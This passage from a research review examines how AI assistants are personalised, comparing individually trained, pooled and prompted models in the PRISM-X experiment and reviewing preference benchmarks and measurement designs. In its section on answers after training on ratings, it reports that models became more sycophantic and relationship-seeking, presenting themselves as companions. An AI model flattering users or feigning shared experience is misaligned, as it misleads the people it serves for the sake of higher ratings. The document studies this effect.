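| Rating out of 100, against generic | +5.78 | +4.33 | −3.61 | 75% |
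| Bid for a weekly subscription, against generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | −$0.22 | 77% |

The individual model led the pooled one by 1.46 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the person's own code may account for anywhere from almost none to nearly half of the total gain. Participants also ranked the four models after talking to all of them. Based on those rankings, the individual model would beat the generic one in an estimated 59% of pairings and the pooled one in 51%, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

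Technical failures make the lead in ratings less secure. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model failed most often. The researchers estimated the 1.46-point lead by adjusting for these errors statistically. When they instead dropped every trial that contained an error, the lead fell to 0.68 points, and when they dropped every participant who had seen one, it fell to 0.41. The pooled model's share of the gain then rises to about 90%. The lead in first choices barely changed when they dropped the trials with errors, so the failures probably don't fully explain it.

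Participants bid the most they would pay each week for a subscription, up to $10. Under the rules, anyone who bid at least the cost price would pay that price rather than their bid, so understating or exaggerating gave no advantage. Nobody received a subscription in the end. Bids for the individual model were 10 cents a week higher than for the pooled one, or about $5 a year, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

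### Longer and more agreeable answers

Some of the improvement came from longer answers. Opening answers averaged 355 characters for the two models trained on ratings, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57, so the 49-character gap between the models trained on ratings and the generic one would multiply them by about 1.25 (1.57^0.49). The pooled model's entire advantage over the generic one in first choices was a factor of 1.31.

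When the researchers held length constant, the pooled model's advantage in first choices disappeared, while the individual model kept a small one (a factor of 1.14). Ratings after full conversations changed less. The individual model still scored 3.26 points above the generic one and the pooled model 2.54 points above it, so the pooled model achieved 78% of the individual model's gain. These adjustments may overcorrect, because a longer answer can contain more useful detail and people may talk for longer to a model they like.

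Training on ratings also changed how the models answered. The researchers had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy and relationship-seeking (a model presenting itself as a companion, for instance by claiming to share the user's experiences). They then estimated how much each trait raised a participant's rating when the other traits and length stayed the same. Multiplying the change in each trait by its effect on ratings gives a rough estimate of how much it contributed to the improvement.

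| Feature | Change after training on ratings | Rating points per unit | Rating points in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |

These products add up to about 6 points. The two models trained on ratings led the two that were not by about 6.9 points on average, so the four features could explain most of the lead. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together make up about 30% of the 6 points. The figures are correlations and may partly reflect other qualities of the answers, but they suggest that the models improved mainly by being more specific and saying more, and less by being more agreeable.

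The individual model scored highest of the four on specificity, sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Some of its lead over the pooled model may therefore come from slightly more flattery for everyone rather than a better fit with each person. The session lasted 52 minutes on average, too short to reveal the kind of harm Cheng and colleagues found.

### Answers that felt personalised

In 79.4% of trials, participants preferred the opening answer that also felt most personalised to them. They may have liked the answer because they recognised that it suited them, or concluded that it was meant for them because they liked it.

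The ratings support the second explanation. Participants also judged, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was that each model knew their preferences and had adapted to them. They rated the individual model 6.99 points above the generic one, but they also rated the pooled model 5.54 points above it, although the pooled model had no information about who they were. They rated the prompted model, which was given a description of them, 3.88 points below the generic one. A developer who asks users whether an assistant feels personal may therefore mostly be measuring whether they like its answers.

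### Whether people agree this much

The individual code may have added little because people want mostly the same things from an answer. In the 2023 survey, participants rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as very important. Average ratings were 86 to 89 out of 100 and varied fairly little. Kirk and colleagues found much less agreement on whether a model should reflect the user's own values, where ratings averaged 54 and varied widely. A pooled model can improve on the agreed qualities for everyone at once. *PRISM-X* describes an initial concern that training on people who want contradictory things might make the model worse for each of them, but reports no such effect.

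The experiment was also poorly suited to finding some individual differences. The choice between paragraphs and lists, which sharply divides raters, hardly comes up in a 50-word answer. A model with 8 billion parameters may have a limited range of styles. A few dozen ratings also provide little information about a person's preferences, especially because many of them compared two answers from the same model, which tended to be similar.

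People's judgements are noisy as well. Participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, so a model that matched someone's taste perfectly would still often lose to another by chance. Changes in taste since 2023 are a less likely explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that the instructions they had written then still represented their preferences.

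The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals without information identifying them. Suppose people who ask about religion tend to want gentle answers, while people who ask about taxation want blunt ones. A model trained on everyone's ratings can learn to answer questions on each subject in the way that people who usually ask about it prefer. If participants returned to the subjects they had discussed in 2023, the pooled model would already have suited them to some extent, and the comparison would understate how much tastes differ.

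The conversations about emotional wellbeing partly test whether the pooled model relied on familiar subjects, because PRISM had no such category. If the model did rely on them, it should have fallen further behind the individual model in these conversations, but the gap changed by only about 0.1 points. That estimate is imprecise, and some people probably discussed their feelings in 2023 anyway, but it doesn't suggest heavy reliance on familiar subjects.

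An average lead can also come from large benefits to a few people. If the individual code raised the ratings of one person in ten by 14.6 points and did nothing for the others, the average lead would still be 1.46 points. People with unusual tastes have the most to gain. Li and colleagues prove that when a majority and a minority disagree, the pooled estimate is further from the minority's preference than from the majority's, and that its distance from the minority's preference grows with the majority's size. If 80% of people always choose one answer and 20% never do, the pooled estimate of 80% is 20 percentage points away from the majority and 80 away from the minority.

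Finally, nobody in the experiment received answers made with another person's code. Without this person-swap test, it is hard to know whether even the 1.46 points came from a match with the person or from some general effect of training with codes. The results are good evidence that a model trained on ratings of short answers learns mainly what people have in common, but much weaker evidence about preferences that only longer answers or months of use would reveal.

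### Why the written descriptions did badly

The prompted model's poor result depends a good deal on details of the experiment, so it doesn't clearly count against ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, which work in a similar way.

Each participant's prompted model was either the 8B or the 70B version of Llama. Surprisingly, participants rated the larger version 6 points lower, for reasons that are unclear. If the two groups were about the same size, the prompted models' average of 3.61 points below the generic model implies that the 8B version was about 0.6 points below it and the 70B version about 6.6. The fairest comparison is between the 8B model with and without a description of the user, and there the description seems to have made almost no difference.

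The prompted models also wrote the shortest answers. With length held constant, they did about as well as the generic model in first choices, but their ratings after full conversations were still 1.96 points lower.

The descriptions may have been of little use. Some contained only details such as age, gender and employment. Others added the participant's own instructions and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their survey and past choices, but participants did not rate these clearly higher. In a published example, a retired man had written that people achieve more through teamwork. His profile listed a preference for facts, clarity, concise answers and a respectful tone, which would describe a large share of the other participants too. A request to be concise may even have hurt, given how much people favoured longer answers.

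Leading assistants use larger and newer models, and ChatGPT draws on its memory selectively. The prompted models, by contrast, received the whole description every time and had to use it in an answer of about 50 words. It is hard to see how someone's age should change a short answer about immigration. The researchers say that prompting probably works better with the most advanced models, which fits the slight improvements that Zhang and colleagues found with two of them. It is safer to conclude that a description helps only if the model can use it well.

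### Simulated participants

Developers often test personalisation methods on simulated users, because testing on real ones is slow and expensive. P-DPO had itself been tested this way. PRISM-X checked how well this works by having GPT-4o repeat the experiment as each participant, using that person's survey answers and written instructions.

After holding their own conversations, the simulated users as a group ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants. But they matched a particular person's favourite in only 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% for random guessing. When GPT-4o instead judged the person's actual conversations, it matched the favourite 40.1% of the time. People agreed with themselves 68.8% of the time.

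A simulator can get the overall ranking right without any information about individuals, as long as it reflects the tastes most people share. It is therefore reasonable to use one to develop a pooled model, but it is a poor test of whether a model suits a particular person. This limitation is also a reason for caution about the PrefDisco results.

When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the first model listed as best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%, although the order was random. They talked about remote work and universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. They were also much more flattering to the models than real people, 90% of whom received the lowest possible score for sycophancy. An assistant tuned to please such users could adapt to traits that few real people have.

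### How people want an assistant to learn about them

After the experiment, participants rated six methods of personalisation for usefulness, comfort and the control it left them. Methods in which the user takes an active part averaged 74.2 out of 100, and those in which the system draws on information about the user without being told their preferences averaged 52.5. The order was fairly intuitive:

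- **Active:** written instructions (about 76) and ratings of answers (73).
- **Passive:** full chat history (64), demographic details (61), psychological characteristics (50), and physical reactions seen through a camera (36).

Participants thought chat history, which memory features depend on, was nearly as useful as their own ratings, but scored it much lower for control. They may have favoured ratings more than most people would, since they had twice signed up for studies that consisted largely of giving ratings.

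Written instructions were the most acceptable method, but models given descriptions of the user gave the least popular answers. Training on ratings was almost as acceptable and gave the most popular answers. But the learned code is a profile made of numbers, so someone who disliked the result could only rate more answers and hope the next version was better. A developer could help by letting users switch their code off, which in P-DPO would only require using the generic code.

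## What people say they want and what they rate highly

People filling in a settings page have to predict what they will like in answers they haven't seen. They seem to do this better for some preferences than for others. In the PRISM data, the qualities participants called important revealed little about which measurable features of an answer they rated highly. Their specific requests for shorter or longer answers were more informative.

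### Comparing answers to the same message

In PRISM's opening survey, participants indicated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), compares these stated priorities with the same people's ratings of models' answers. It uses 29,347 answers that 1,396 participants rated at the start of conversations, when up to four models replied to the same message.

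A generous participant gives high ratings to everything, and an easy question gets good answers from every model. To remove such effects, Chen and colleagues compared only the answers that one person received to one message:

rating = conversation level + sum of (weight × feature) + model + position + error

The conversation level is the same for every answer to the message, so it cancels out when those answers are compared. The model and position terms adjust for how much people generally like each model and where an answer appeared on the screen. A feature's weight is the number of extra rating points associated with it after these adjustments.

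Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text. They designed seven to match attributes in the survey. For example, the density of numbers and capitalised words was meant to match "factual and informative". The other five, including length and formatting, did not match any survey attribute.

Length had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Relevance to the message came next at 3.69, and the figure for lists and headings was 1.93. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower, while words of caution made almost no difference (0.05). As with Arena's votes, longer answers may have rated higher partly because they had more substance. Later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the figure for length was only 1.84 points.

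The answers also covered a narrow range of lengths. They came from 2023 models that were told to stay within 50 words, and the median answer had 57. About 13% broke off mid-sentence at a length limit. People who preferred 70 words to 40 may have wanted a complete explanation, and their preference doesn't show whether they would choose 700 words over 400. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health advice, participants said they valued longer answers but more often reported scanning them for the relevant parts.

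### Three ways to measure an attribute

If stated priorities match ratings, people who care more about an attribute should reward it more. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight depend on the person:

weight = average weight + γ × stated priority

A positive γ means people who gave the attribute a higher priority also rewarded it more. Because many participants called nearly everything important, Chen and colleagues used relative priorities. If someone's importance ratings average 78 with a standard deviation of 12, a 90 for factuality counts as a priority of +1.

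In the test planned in advance, which used the seven designed text features, γ averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. The test therefore showed no reliable link between what people said mattered and the features meant to represent it.

The text features may have been poor measures of the attributes. Participants also rated how factual and informative they found their chosen answer, and these ratings had almost no association with the density of numbers and capitalised words, but were more strongly associated with length. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the text features with two other measures of each attribute.

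| Measure | How it works for "factual and informative" | Average γ over all attributes, measures tested together | Average γ, measures tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in the text | Density of numbers and capitalised words | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Predicted from text features | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict that readers find an answer informative | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Perceived by other people | How informative other participants found that model's answers on average | 0.85 | 0.93 |

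People who gave an attribute a high priority favoured models that others perceived as strong on it. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06, so the match was at least partly specific to the attribute. It didn't arise only because some models are better at everything, although a model that people found informative usually also seemed creative and helpful.

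Some of the perceived measure's lead may come from averaging many people's judgements, which removes noise that remains in measures of a single answer. Its lead over the measure predicted from text features could also be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that "informative" means something to the people who ask for it, even if counting numbers and names does not capture it.

### Requests for shorter or longer answers

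After each conversation, participants wrote about what had been good or bad and what they would change. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests about length. They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer answers at least once.

Each conversation's score is the share of the participant's other conversations with requests for shorter answers minus the share with requests for longer ones. The weight on length was 6.16 points lower at a score of 1 than at a score of 0. Someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations, and longer answers in none, would have a score of 0.2 and a weight of about 4.3, compared with 5.56 at a score of 0. This person still tends to rate longer answers higher, so an assistant that made every answer brief because of that one request would probably overdo it.

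The link was weaker (−3.50) but still present when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities among the seven survey attributes added no detectable information about the weight on length.

Requests had no detectable link with ratings in the same conversation (−0.39, p = 0.54), where one might expect the closest match. Some people may choose the longest answer and then complain that it was too long. The search rules used to find requests were also crude. An independent coder judged that about three-quarters of the requests the rules found were real, but that the rules had found only about one in five of the requests in the comments. Chen and colleagues added this analysis after writing their plan, so it needs repeating on new data.

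### Why stable differences barely improved predictions

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A pooled model, which used no personal information, was right 65.8% of the time. Adding either people's comments from other conversations or their past ratings of each model raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770. This was the largest gain from any personal information. Adding people's stated priorities for the text features lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, and adding demographics and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55. A better pooled model, also without personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

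In earlier work, people's self-descriptions and stated preferences were similarly weak predictors of their choices. *Drift* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo used both to predict PRISM participants' choices and was right about 57% of the time, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

People's tastes still differ. The average weight on length was 0.23, and Chen and colleagues estimated that stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17, both measured in standard deviations of each person's own ratings. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people generally prefer shorter answers. These people are hard to identify because the median person had six conversations, each with at most four opening answers to compare.

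Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately in each. Across the twelve features, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. But one would expect a near-zero correlation from such short histories even if tastes are stable. In simulated data with real, stable differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was only 0.044.

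The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough idea of how much history would be enough. If r is the correlation between estimates from two equal sets of conversations, the reliability of an estimate from k times as many is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An estimate from about three conversations has a reliability of r = 0.044, and one from six has a reliability of 0.08. Reaching 0.5 would take about 65 conversations. A daily user has that many within a few months, but would also have to rate several answers in each one.

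Even an exact estimate of how much weight a person gives to length would leave most predictions unchanged. On the original scale, stable differences in this weight had a standard deviation of 4.39 points, so someone one standard deviation below the average of 5.6 has a weight of about 1.2. If two answers differ in length by one standard deviation, knowing this person's weight changes the predicted winner only when the shorter answer is ahead on everything else by between 1.2 and 5.6 points. That range is narrow compared with the 52 points that participants' ratings of answers to the same message typically spanned.

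### Readers' tastes in fiction

Tastes in fiction ought to be more personal. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits, their favourite genres and the importance they placed on qualities such as rich characters and surprising plots. Each reader then read 100 pairs of passages of about 150 words and chose one from each pair. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa of 0.14).

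A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other 10 with 75.8% accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini, given only the reader's survey answers and demographic details, was 61.4% accurate. Chung and colleagues concluded that stated preferences were of limited use for predicting choices.

The 75.8% figure is too optimistic, however, because Chung and colleagues tested the model after each of ten training rounds and kept the best result. A program that made fresh random guesses in every round would average about 74% for its best score on ten pairs. A real model's predictions change less between rounds, so the inflation is smaller, but it could still be large. A simpler method that did not select its best round reached about 62% from the same 90 choices, hardly better than the survey answers.

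The survey answers may have added little. Without any information about the readers, o4-mini predicted the majority's choice about 68% of the time. At the reported level of agreement, an individual reader sides with the majority of three about 79% of the time. Predicting the majority's choice with o4-mini's accuracy would therefore match an individual's choice roughly 60% of the time (0.68 × 0.79 + 0.32 × 0.21). Predictions that used the readers' survey answers were barely more accurate.

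Some readers' stated preferences did match their choices. In one group of nine readers who made similar choices, all said they enjoyed crime, mysteries or thrillers, and they tended to choose suspenseful passages. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that general readers and literary experts weighted features of a text differently, although the two groups came from different datasets.

Part of literary taste may be hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting which texts succeed. The first used written criteria and checks that a program could run, and the second also learned directly from the texts and their success. For stories rated by online crowds, the first captured only 57% of the preference that the second could predict. Two annotators noticed that the texts whose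 appeal the criteria missed were often clear, surprising or novel, qualities that are easier to recognise than to specify. These results concern shared taste, so they don't directly measure how well individuals can describe their own.

### What the gap implies for settings

People's ratings may differ from what they say they want because they don't know what drives their judgements. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their choices with plausible theories about what should have mattered. If this is the main problem, menus and written instructions are both unreliable, and an assistant would do better to learn from people's choices.

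Other experiments suggest that people can have good insight into their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much each attribute had influenced them. The average correlations between their reports and the weights inferred from their choices were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were probably not just inferring their tastes from what they had picked.

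But Morris and colleagues' task made accurate reports easier. Each option came with a list of its attributes, and about half of the participants choosing homes relied on only one attribute. The study also asked for reports after participants had chosen, whereas PRISM's participants stated their priorities beforehand and had to judge how informative each answer was. People may therefore write better instructions after comparing some answers than when they first open the settings.

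Another explanation is that researchers measured the wrong things. In that case, a menu of adjectives can work if the developer and users mean the same thing by each adjective. A developer who makes an assistant "warmer" by adding sympathetic phrases may change the text without making it seem warm to anyone. To check this, the developer would need to ask people to rate how warm the answers seem, because the number of sympathetic phrases could rise whether or not the answers seem warmer.

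Preferences may also vary with the task. In PRISM, length mattered more when people wrote longer messages or discussed controversial subjects, and the weight people gave to length varied about as much between one person's conversations as between people. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) showed people pairs of answers, one from an ordinary model and one from a model trained to act less like an oracle on personal questions. People who were asked only which they preferred chose the retrained model's answer 46% of the time, while those told that they wanted to reason through the situation themselves chose it 53% of the time. A setting that always applied would suit only one of these purposes, but a conditional custom instruction could cover both.

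The length requests, the match with perceived attributes and the accurate reports about homes are all evidence that poor self-insight isn't the whole explanation. Poor measures and changing preferences both seem to contribute, but we cannot tell from the PRISM data how much each matters. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would ask people about the attributes and features of answers, then vary the two independently.

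For length, the evidence favours a concrete instruction over an adjective such as "concise". A limit of 150 words leaves the developer little room for interpretation, and the user can check whether the assistant obeyed it. Specific examples may also help with other preferences. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) found that models predicted people's ratings better when given those people's reviews of particular items than when given a general description of their tastes. But a language model wrote those descriptions from the reviews, so descriptions people write themselves might work better.

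Adjectives are still useful for qualities that are hard to specify, such as wit. A settings page could combine the two by showing two answers to one of the user's own questions, letting them pick one, and asking why it was better. If the user replies "it was shorter", the assistant could offer to save a word limit and ask which kinds of question it should cover.

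## How to measure whose preferences an answer follows

Together, seven tests can separate what the developer, the pool of raters and the individual user contribute to an answer. Each test misses something that another detects. Existing benchmarks for personalised models often omit the two most informative comparisons: one with a model trained on everybody's ratings, and one with answers produced using another person's profile.

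### Comparing the default, the pool and the person

In a three-baseline comparison, each person writes a request and rates three answers, shown unlabelled and in random order. One answer comes from the developer's default model, one from a model trained on users' pooled preferences, and one from a model trained on that person's own preferences. The comparison measures how much ratings rise from the default to the pooled model, and from the pooled model to the individual one. *PRISM-X* ran this comparison and found that most of the gain came from pooled training.

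As in that experiment, the comparison can't isolate the developer's share, which is already in the default. Ratings also depend on what is shown alongside an answer. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated a working model 1.69 points higher for each competing model whose first answer failed with an error message. That increase is larger than the individual model's lead over the pooled one, so a weak competing model can distort small differences.

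In a person-swap test, each participant rates answers made with their own profile and with someone else's, without knowing which is which. The other profile should come from a randomly chosen participant with about as much history, since answers based on less history could get lower ratings for that reason alone.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, ran a version of this test with a language model as the judge. They generated a description of each PRISM participant from that person's past choices, then had GPT-4o mini compare it with what either that participant or a random one had said they wanted from an AI. With their best descriptions, the judge found a strong match with the right person 56.1% of the time and with a random person 46% to 47% of the time. Most of the matches probably arose because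 many people ask for clear, accurate answers, so the 56.1% figure alone would have overstated how well the descriptions captured individuals.

A swap test can also overstate the benefit of a profile. If a stranger's profile makes answers worse than no profile would, a person's own profile can score much better than the stranger's while improving answers very little. The test therefore also needs a version with no profile, which the three-baseline comparison includes.

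### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs both tests together, and people rate four versions of an assistant out of 100. The figures are invented.

| Version | Mean rating | Gain over the row above | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's default | 55 | | |
| Pooled model | 61 | 6 | Preferences that people share |
| Pooled model with another person's profile | 61.5 | 0.5 | Having any profile |
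| Pooled model with the person's own profile | 63 | 1.5 | A match with the person |

Another person's profile might help slightly because any profile encourages the model to be more specific, whoever it describes.

Users could have 6 of the 8 points between the first and last rows without telling the developer anything about themselves, but in a benchmark that compared only those two rows, all 8 would appear as a gain from personalisation. Someone deciding whether to let an assistant keep a year of their conversations should weigh the loss of privacy against the other 2 points, of which only 1.5 depend on the profile being theirs.

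The headline figure can also rank methods in the wrong order. A rival method that scores +6 would rank below one that scores +8, even if 3 of the rival's points came from the pool and 3 from a match with the person, which would make it twice as good at fitting individuals. In that case, the developer might do best to combine it with the higher-scoring method's pooled training.

The split depends partly on whether the developer adds pooled training or the profile first. If the default's answers were too short for most people, either one might fix this, and the improvement would be attributed to whichever came first. A profile added straight to the default might therefore appear to add 4 points instead of 2. Testing that combination, without pooled training, would show how much the two effects overlap.

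### How many ratings a small difference needs

A difference of 1.5 points is hard to detect because people's ratings vary so much. In *PRISM-X*, the ratings had a variance of about 476 even after the researchers accounted for the model, the topic, technical errors and how generous each participant was. That is a standard deviation of about 22 points. If each participant rates both versions in every round, the number of rounds needed is roughly

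n = 2 × variance × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table applies the formula to the gains in the example.

| Gain to detect | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 8 points (the headline) | about 120 |
| 6 points (the pool) | about 210 |
| 1.5 points (the match with the person) | about 3,300 |
| 0.5 points (any profile) | about 30,000 |

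If each person did four rounds, 3,300 rounds would take about 830 people. *PRISM-X* had 530 people and about 2,115 rounds, which gave it roughly a 61% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points. If each person instead rated one version once, differences in how generously people rate would add about 144 to the variance, and the test would need around 8,600 people.

A small study can therefore get the overall result right without showing whether answers follow the individual user's preferences. With 120 rounds, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way, so researchers could not tell whether a matching profile added 1.5 points or nothing. The 0.5 points from having any profile would be too small to measure in almost any realistic study, although a developer with millions of users could do it.

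The formula treats every round as independent. If a profile helps some people much more than others, extra rounds with the same people add less information, and the developer would do better to recruit more people. Recording each person's gain would also show whether a small average gain comes from a large benefit to a few people.

### Comparing the user's influence with the developer's

Ratings show which answer people like, but the user's and developer's influence can also be measured in the answers themselves. One way is to divide up the variance of some feature, such as length, using the model

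feature = mean + version + user + (version × user) + noise

To fit it, a researcher sends the same requests from several users' accounts to several versions of an assistant, repeating each request. The researcher then compares how much of the variance in the answers comes from the user with how much comes from the version. In this invented example, each cell is the average length in words of enough answers to remove almost all the noise.

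| | Old version | New version | User's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 120 | 180 | 150 |
| Tom | 160 | 260 | 210 |
| Version's average | 140 | 220 | 180 |

The users' averages are 30 words either side of the overall mean, and the versions' averages are 40 either side. The remaining 10 words in each cell are the interaction, which arises because the update lengthened Tom's answers more than Maya's. The squares of these numbers are 900, 1,600 and 100, so the version accounts for about 62% of the variance and the user for 35%. The developer's update changed the length of answers more than the two users' settings did.

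Anything that all versions have in common is part of the mean and counts towards nobody's share. For example, if every version gives advice without first asking a question, this method will miss that habit, even if the developer's training is a strong cause of it. Including other companies' assistants in the comparison would expose some of these habits. The shares also depend on the sample, since two users with similar tastes will seem to have little influence. A large user share is not necessarily good, because it includes changes based on wrong guesses about the user.

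The request-response slope measures how far an answer moves when a user asks for something. Length is the easiest case. A researcher asks for answers of various lengths, counts the words and fits the line

length = b × requested length + (1 − b) × default length

Suppose the default is 250 words, a request for 50 words produces 130, and a request for 400 produces 340. Then b, the weight on the user's request, is (340 − 130) / (400 − 50), or 0.6, and the default has the other 40%. A b of 1 would mean that the assistant did exactly as asked, and a b of 0 that it ignored the request.

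Warmth has no natural unit, so readers who don't know which setting was used would have to rate the answers. If the setting offers only "less", "default" and "more", the researcher can report how far the ratings move between them but not what fraction of the request the assistant met. Even for length, a single slope can hide the limits of what the assistant will do. It might follow requests for 100 to 300 words closely but never write less or more than that, which a graph of the individual answers would show.

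The slope also does not measure what else changed in the answer. For example, an assistant could reach the requested length by leaving out a warning about drug interactions. A slope below 1 is not always a fault either, since someone who asks for 50 words about combining two medicines may be better off with 80.

A fixed-settings test keeps a user's instructions, settings and memory constant while the developer updates the model, then compares the resulting shift in answers with the shift the user's setting produces. If choosing "less warm" lowers readers' warmth ratings by 10 points and an update raises them by 6, the update has undone more than half of the change the user asked for.

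Running the same requests from a second account with default settings helps show how the setting works. If the update makes answers on both accounts warmer by the same amount, the setting is probably relative to the default. If only the default account's answers become warmer, the setting probably works more like a fixed level. The researcher should also collect two batches of answers before the update to measure how much answers vary when nothing has changed.

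The main difficulty is timing, because the researcher has to collect answers before an update that may come without warning, and cannot go back if the developer withdraws the old model. The assistant's memory is also hard to hold constant when a background process revises it. Even a well-controlled comparison shows only that the answers changed, and the user may prefer the new ones.

### Testing belief and endorsement

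People may like an answer more because they think it was made for them. A placebo test measures this effect by labelling some generic answers as personalised. The cleanest design tests every combination of label and content, as in this invented example.

| Content | Labelled generic | Labelled personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Generic answer | 60 | 63 |
| Personalised answer | 62 | 65 |

Here the label raises ratings by 3 points and the content raises them by 2. A developer that told users about the personalisation and compared their ratings with other users' would find a gain of 5 points and might credit all of it to better answers. In earlier research, controls that did nothing also made people more satisfied with a social media feed.

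Personalisation can work even when there is a placebo effect, as in the example, where the content adds 2 points under either label. The label could also lower ratings among people who dislike being profiled. The effect may fade after a few weeks, which researchers cannot see in one session. Because the test deceives people, researchers should tell them afterwards which labels were false.

Delayed endorsement measures the share of people who choose to keep a style after using it for some weeks and learning why the assistant adopted it. The explanation might say that the assistant became more agreeable because they rated agreeable answers higher, and include examples. One group should be asked after the delay alone and another after both the delay and the explanation, because otherwise boredom with the style could be mistaken for an objection to how the assistant adopted it.

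The wording of the question can affect the result. Nearly all the returning participants in *PRISM-X* endorsed their old instructions, yet 46.8% edited them when given the chance. The edits were small on average, so they don't show that many people changed their minds, but they suggest that people approve an existing preference more readily than they would write it again. A good test would ask people to choose a style afresh instead of confirming their old one.

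Delayed endorsement comes closest to measuring endorsed preferences, but people's tastes may still have adapted to the assistant, so they should use an alternative for several weeks before being asked. The wording of the disclosure can also influence their answers, since "the assistant learned to flatter you" and "the assistant learned what you enjoy" may describe the same training. People who hated the style may have stopped using the assistant before they could be asked.

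### What existing benchmarks measure

Benchmarks mostly test whether a model can predict or obey a preference, which is easier to score than whether its answers suit the person. Some of them replace people altogether. For *PersonalLLM* (2025), Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight good answers to each of 10,402 requests and created simulated users from ten existing reward models. Each user's score for an answer is a weighted average of the reward models' scores:

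user's score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₀ × score₁₀

Each simulated user has a different set of weights. For about half of the requests, one answer won a majority of these users' votes. When Zollo and colleagues instead had a single reward model score answers on behalf of described personas, one answer won a majority for close to 90% of requests, so the weighted users disagree much more than the personas do.

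However, these simulated users are blends of reward models that developers trained, mostly to represent general preferences. A method that fits them well has learned which blend each user is, and a real person's taste may not match any such blend. The researchers also choose how widely the blend weights vary between users, which determines how much the users disagree and therefore how much personalisation can achieve. Zollo and colleagues offer the users as a way to develop methods, for which they seem reasonable, and do not claim that they depict human behaviour faithfully.

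Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from the choices of 854 real people in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept only people with at least five comparisons, requests that GPT-4o mini classified as suitable for personalisation, and pairs of answers on which five model judges disagreed strongly. This filtering should favour personalisation by removing cases where nearly everyone prefers the same answer. It may also keep near-ties, where people choose almost at random.

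A pooled reward model still predicted choices better than three existing personalised ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted 64.3% of choices in the PRISM part, compared with 58.2% for the best personalised model, and 68.3% in the Arena part, compared with 56.7%. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the pooled model could also learn from the unfiltered data. But when Ryan and colleagues added their own descriptions of users to the pooled model, its accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell in others, and every change was within the margin of error.

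PrefEval tests something closer to the request-response slope, but it scores each answer only as pass or fail. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, wrote 1,000 pairs, each with a preference and a later request, and expressed each preference in three ways. A user might say that they dislike jazz, discuss other subjects, then ask what to do in New Orleans. The model fails if it recommends a jazz club. A language model scored the answers, and a manual check of 200 verdicts found errors in 5%.

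Most of the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, followed under 10% of preferences after ten intervening exchanges. The more lasting finding is that a reminder helped a lot. In questions about restaurants, adding one sentence telling the model to consider the user's preferences raised the share that OpenAI's o1-preview followed from 50% to 98%, and the share that Gemini 1.5 Pro followed from 7% to 91%. These models could evidently find and follow the preference, but often didn't without a reminder. A developer's decision about when to remind the model can therefore matter as much as the model's ability.

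In every PrefEval request, the user's stated preference applies. A model that brought up every remembered preference in every answer would therefore do well on it, although people would find this irritating. PrefEval needs a companion set of requests for which the right response is to ignore the stated preference.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful framework for interpreting such results. It compares eight methods on three datasets and argues that the room for personalisation lies between two limits. The lower limit is how well a pooled model already predicts people's choices, and the upper limit is how consistent those people are.

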